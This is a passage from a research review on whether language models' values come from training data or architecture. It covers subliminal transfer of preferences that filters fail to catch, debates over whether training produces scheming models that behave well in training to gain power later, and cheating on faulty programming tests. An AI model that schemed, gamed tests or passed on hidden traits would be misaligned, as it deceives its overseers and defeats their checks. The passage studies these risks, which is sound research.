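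*SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports a related result for much larger models. Pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash were given only supervised fine-tuning, then compared with the production versions, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. Their scores were very similar on tests of ethical dilemmas, refusals and cheating at programming tasks. This suggests that reinforcement learning contributed little to these behaviours in Gemini, but it doesn't separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of pretraining.

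Other results suggest that pretraining matters more. Christian and colleagues traced the different values of their reward models to the pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma, before any instruction training. This may be compatible with Bhatia and colleagues' findings. WildChat and Alpaca contain many answers on the topics Bhatia and colleagues tested, while Tice and colleagues' post-training data rarely covered the behaviour under test. A value from pretraining may survive mainly where later training data contain little that would change it.

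### Preferences that are invisible in the data

When a model gets an unwanted trait from fine-tuning data, deleting the examples that show the trait often works surprisingly poorly, Google DeepMind reports in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* The team considers seven possible explanations, and the cause is still uncertain. Experiments on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs that have no apparent connection to it, show one way this can happen.

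One example is the animal preferences that Tang and colleagues passed from teacher to student through lists of numbers. They tested Pythia models, OLMo models and pairs of different models. As before, a run succeeds if the student favours the animal more than every control student does.

| Difference between teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs, in percentage points |
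|---|---|---|
| None (OLMo) | 86% | 9.6 |
| Pretraining text (OLMo) | 37% | 2.1 |
| Initial weights (OLMo) | 48% | 3.4 |
| Both text and initial weights (OLMo) | 37% | 2.5 |
| Size (Pythia) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Model family (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between dissimilar models is therefore possible but much weaker. In the last row, chance alone would rarely make more than about 4% of runs succeed.

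The teacher passed on part of its preference through how often it used each number. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's 10,000 lists. They then took lists from a model without the preference and replaced every number with a random draw from those frequencies. This removed any pattern in the order of the numbers, but the new lists still passed on 40–92% of the original effect in Pythia. They passed on only 5–36% in OLMo, so other patterns must matter more there.

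An invented example shows why such a signal is hard to find. Suppose the number 412 normally makes up 1% of the numbers in a dataset, and the teacher's preference raises this to 1.2%. In a sample of 10,000 numbers, 412 would appear about 120 times instead of 100. The count varies by about 10 by chance alone, so the excess is barely noticeable, even to someone who knows the normal rate. Training can still combine many small shifts like this one into a preference.

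The signal can also be in the teacher's probabilities rather than the text, so a search of the text would miss it. In another experiment, the student continued ordinary passages that didn't mention bears, and the teacher supplied only its probabilities for each next token. The student still acquired the teacher's preference for bears. When student and teacher came from the same model, removing 43 animal-name tokens from the training signal greatly weakened the transfer but didn't eliminate it.

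Two models with different designs may share a preference because both were trained on outputs from the same earlier model, even if a search of their training text finds no source for it. An experimenter could then wrongly attribute the preference to something that all transformers have in common. To check, the experimenter would have to regenerate those outputs with a teacher model that lacks the preference, then train the models again. Tang and colleagues used this kind of control for their student models.

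Most of the detailed experiments used very small models, and they tested only preferences for animals, trees and colours. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after so much training that the student's general language ability suffered. The results show that hidden inheritance is possible, but not how much it contributes to the values of large assistants.

### Whether simpler goals have an advantage

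The evidence so far favours data and training methods as the sources of values, but some researchers argue that inductive bias could matter more for a capable model that pursues goals. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) point out that training rewards behaviour, and several goals can produce the same behaviour in training. This is the same situation as an equal-evidence training set. They argue that training may then favour a goal that is easy to describe in terms of the model's inputs.

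Evolution, for example, selected animals for passing on their genes but produced animals that avoid pain. The body registers pain directly, but working out how a stubbed toe affects how many descendants an animal has would take a long calculation.

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) considers models that behave well in training as a way to gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could give a model a reason to do this, because power is useful for many purposes. The counting argument is that far more goals lead to scheming than to honest good behaviour, so training is more likely to produce one of them. A related simplicity argument is that, with so many such goals, some will be simpler than the one the developers intended. Carlsmith doubts that the difference in simplicity matters much, since a capable model already needs some representation of what its developers want. Even so, Carlsmith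 puts the chance of scheming at about 25% if developers use ordinary methods to train goal-directed models that are capable of it.

Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks can't generalise. For example, the network that Valle Pérez and colleagues studied has seven on/off inputs, which can be combined in 128 ways. If the training data give the right output for 64 of these combinations, 2⁶⁴ functions fit the data, and only one of them is right on the other 64. On average, the functions get half of those 64 right. Counting them equally would therefore predict that training doesn't help with new combinations, but real networks often do much better than that.

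Belrose and Pope also reject the idea that a network has a separate component for its goal, and that training selects this goal from a long list of candidates. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at 0.1% or less.

One answer is to count settings of the weights instead of functions or goals. Simple functions take up more of these settings, which helps explain why networks generalise. But then the number of scheming goals no longer decides the matter, because their complexity counts too. Suppose each extra bit of description halves a goal's share of the weight settings, and the intended goal takes 20 bits. If there are 1,024 scheming goals of 30 bits each, their combined share is

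1,024 × 2⁻³⁰ = 2⁻²⁰

which equals the share of the intended goal. If they took 25 bits each, their combined share would be 32 times as large, and at 35 bits it would be 32 times smaller. Nobody knows the real numbers, and the calculation assumes that training picks evenly among the settings that fit, which at least some optimisers don't do.

Carlsmith also offers a weaker version of the counting argument, which doesn't treat all goals as equally likely. He argues only that many goals would lead to scheming and that we know of no strong reason why training would avoid them, so we should take the possibility seriously. The comparison with generalisation is less of a problem for this version. But this version relies on our not knowing what training selects, so it should become less convincing as experiments show us. The dispute therefore depends on experimental evidence, which counting goals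 can't provide.

### Which tests could help

An untrained control can't show whether a language model's values come from its data or its architecture. A language model with random weights produces meaningless text and has no preference between honesty and deception. The absence of a preference doesn't rule out an architectural cause, since attention sinks also appear only after training, even though they depend partly on the architecture.

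An equal-evidence training set would test the simplicity argument more directly. For example, an experimenter could reward a model for writing programs on tasks where passing the automatic tests and doing what the user asked always coincide, and then give it tasks with faulty tests, where it has to choose between the two. Repeating this with many pairs of goals would show whether models tend to choose the goal with the shorter description. The experimenter would have to fix the measure of description length in advance. Both goals would also have to be equally visible in training, because networks can rely on one cue over another simply because its signal is stronger.

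Pretraining makes such a test harder to interpret because ordinary text already contains a lot about tests, cheating and helpful assistants. Tice and colleagues found that changing about 1% of the text could shift a model's choices by tens of percentage points. A modest amount of data therefore outweighed any built-in bias their model had on those questions. However, they measured answers to short scenarios, and the result might differ for a goal that develops through long reinforcement learning.

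### Form and content

A possible compromise is that architecture can favour only the form of a solution, such as a short rule or one that uses nearby text, while data and rewards supply its content. A thought experiment supports part of this. Suppose "cat" and "dog" are single tokens, and someone swaps them everywhere in the training data. The initial weights for both tokens are drawn from the same distribution, so over many seeds the new models would have the same preferences as the old ones with the words exchanged. The network's design therefore can't favour dogs as such. The label reversal by Bhatia and colleagues also supports the compromise, since the same network moved towards support or opposition depending on which answers they marked as preferred.

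But the strict version of the claim is false. Overlapping pooling can give image networks a small advantage for horizontal and vertical edges, which is a preference for particular content. In language models, Lesci and colleagues found that giving a string of characters its own token raised its probability by up to 17 times. If "cat" were one token and "dog" were three, swapping the words would no longer be neutral.

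Form can also favour some content indirectly. Pleasing the user now and improving the user's life over many years differ in how far ahead a model must predict and how many concepts it needs. An architecture that favours short calculations could therefore favour the first goal without any built-in concept of a user. So the distinction between form and content doesn't refute Hubinger and colleagues. It does suggest looking for a preference that stays the same when the wording and subject change but shifts when one goal becomes harder to compute.

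### The missing comparisons of architecture

None of these studies trained clearly different architectures on the same pretraining and post-training data and then compared their values. Tice and colleagues used a single architecture. Llama differs from Qwen and Gemma in both architecture and pretraining text, while Talkie and its twin share an architecture. Tang and colleagues varied the model family, but they measured whether a student model could acquire a preference, not which preferences each architecture develops by itself.

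The closest existing material may be Allen-Zhu's pairs of models with and without Canon layers, trained on the same text in the same order. Giving both models in each pair the same post-training, then asking them the same questions about values, would test the effect of one small architectural change. Comparing a transformer with a model that compresses earlier text into a fixed-size memory would be more revealing, provided both used the same tokeniser.

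Such a comparison would take a lot of compute. Each run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 GPU-hours. Testing two architectures with two kinds of added documents, using three seeds for each combination, would take 12 runs, or 240,000 GPU-hours. Adding the documents late in training would roughly halve that. The experimenter could train each architecture three times on ordinary text, then train two copies of each of the six models further, one on documents about aligned AI and the other on documents about misaligned AI. Each continuation would take only about 36 GPU-hours if it added 1 billion tokens to the first 550 billion.

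If misalignment scores vary by 5 points between seeds, using three seeds would give a standard error of about 3 points for the average effect of architecture and 6 points for its interaction with the documents. The experiment could then detect that one architecture responds to the documents 20 points more strongly than another, but it would probably miss a difference of 5 points.
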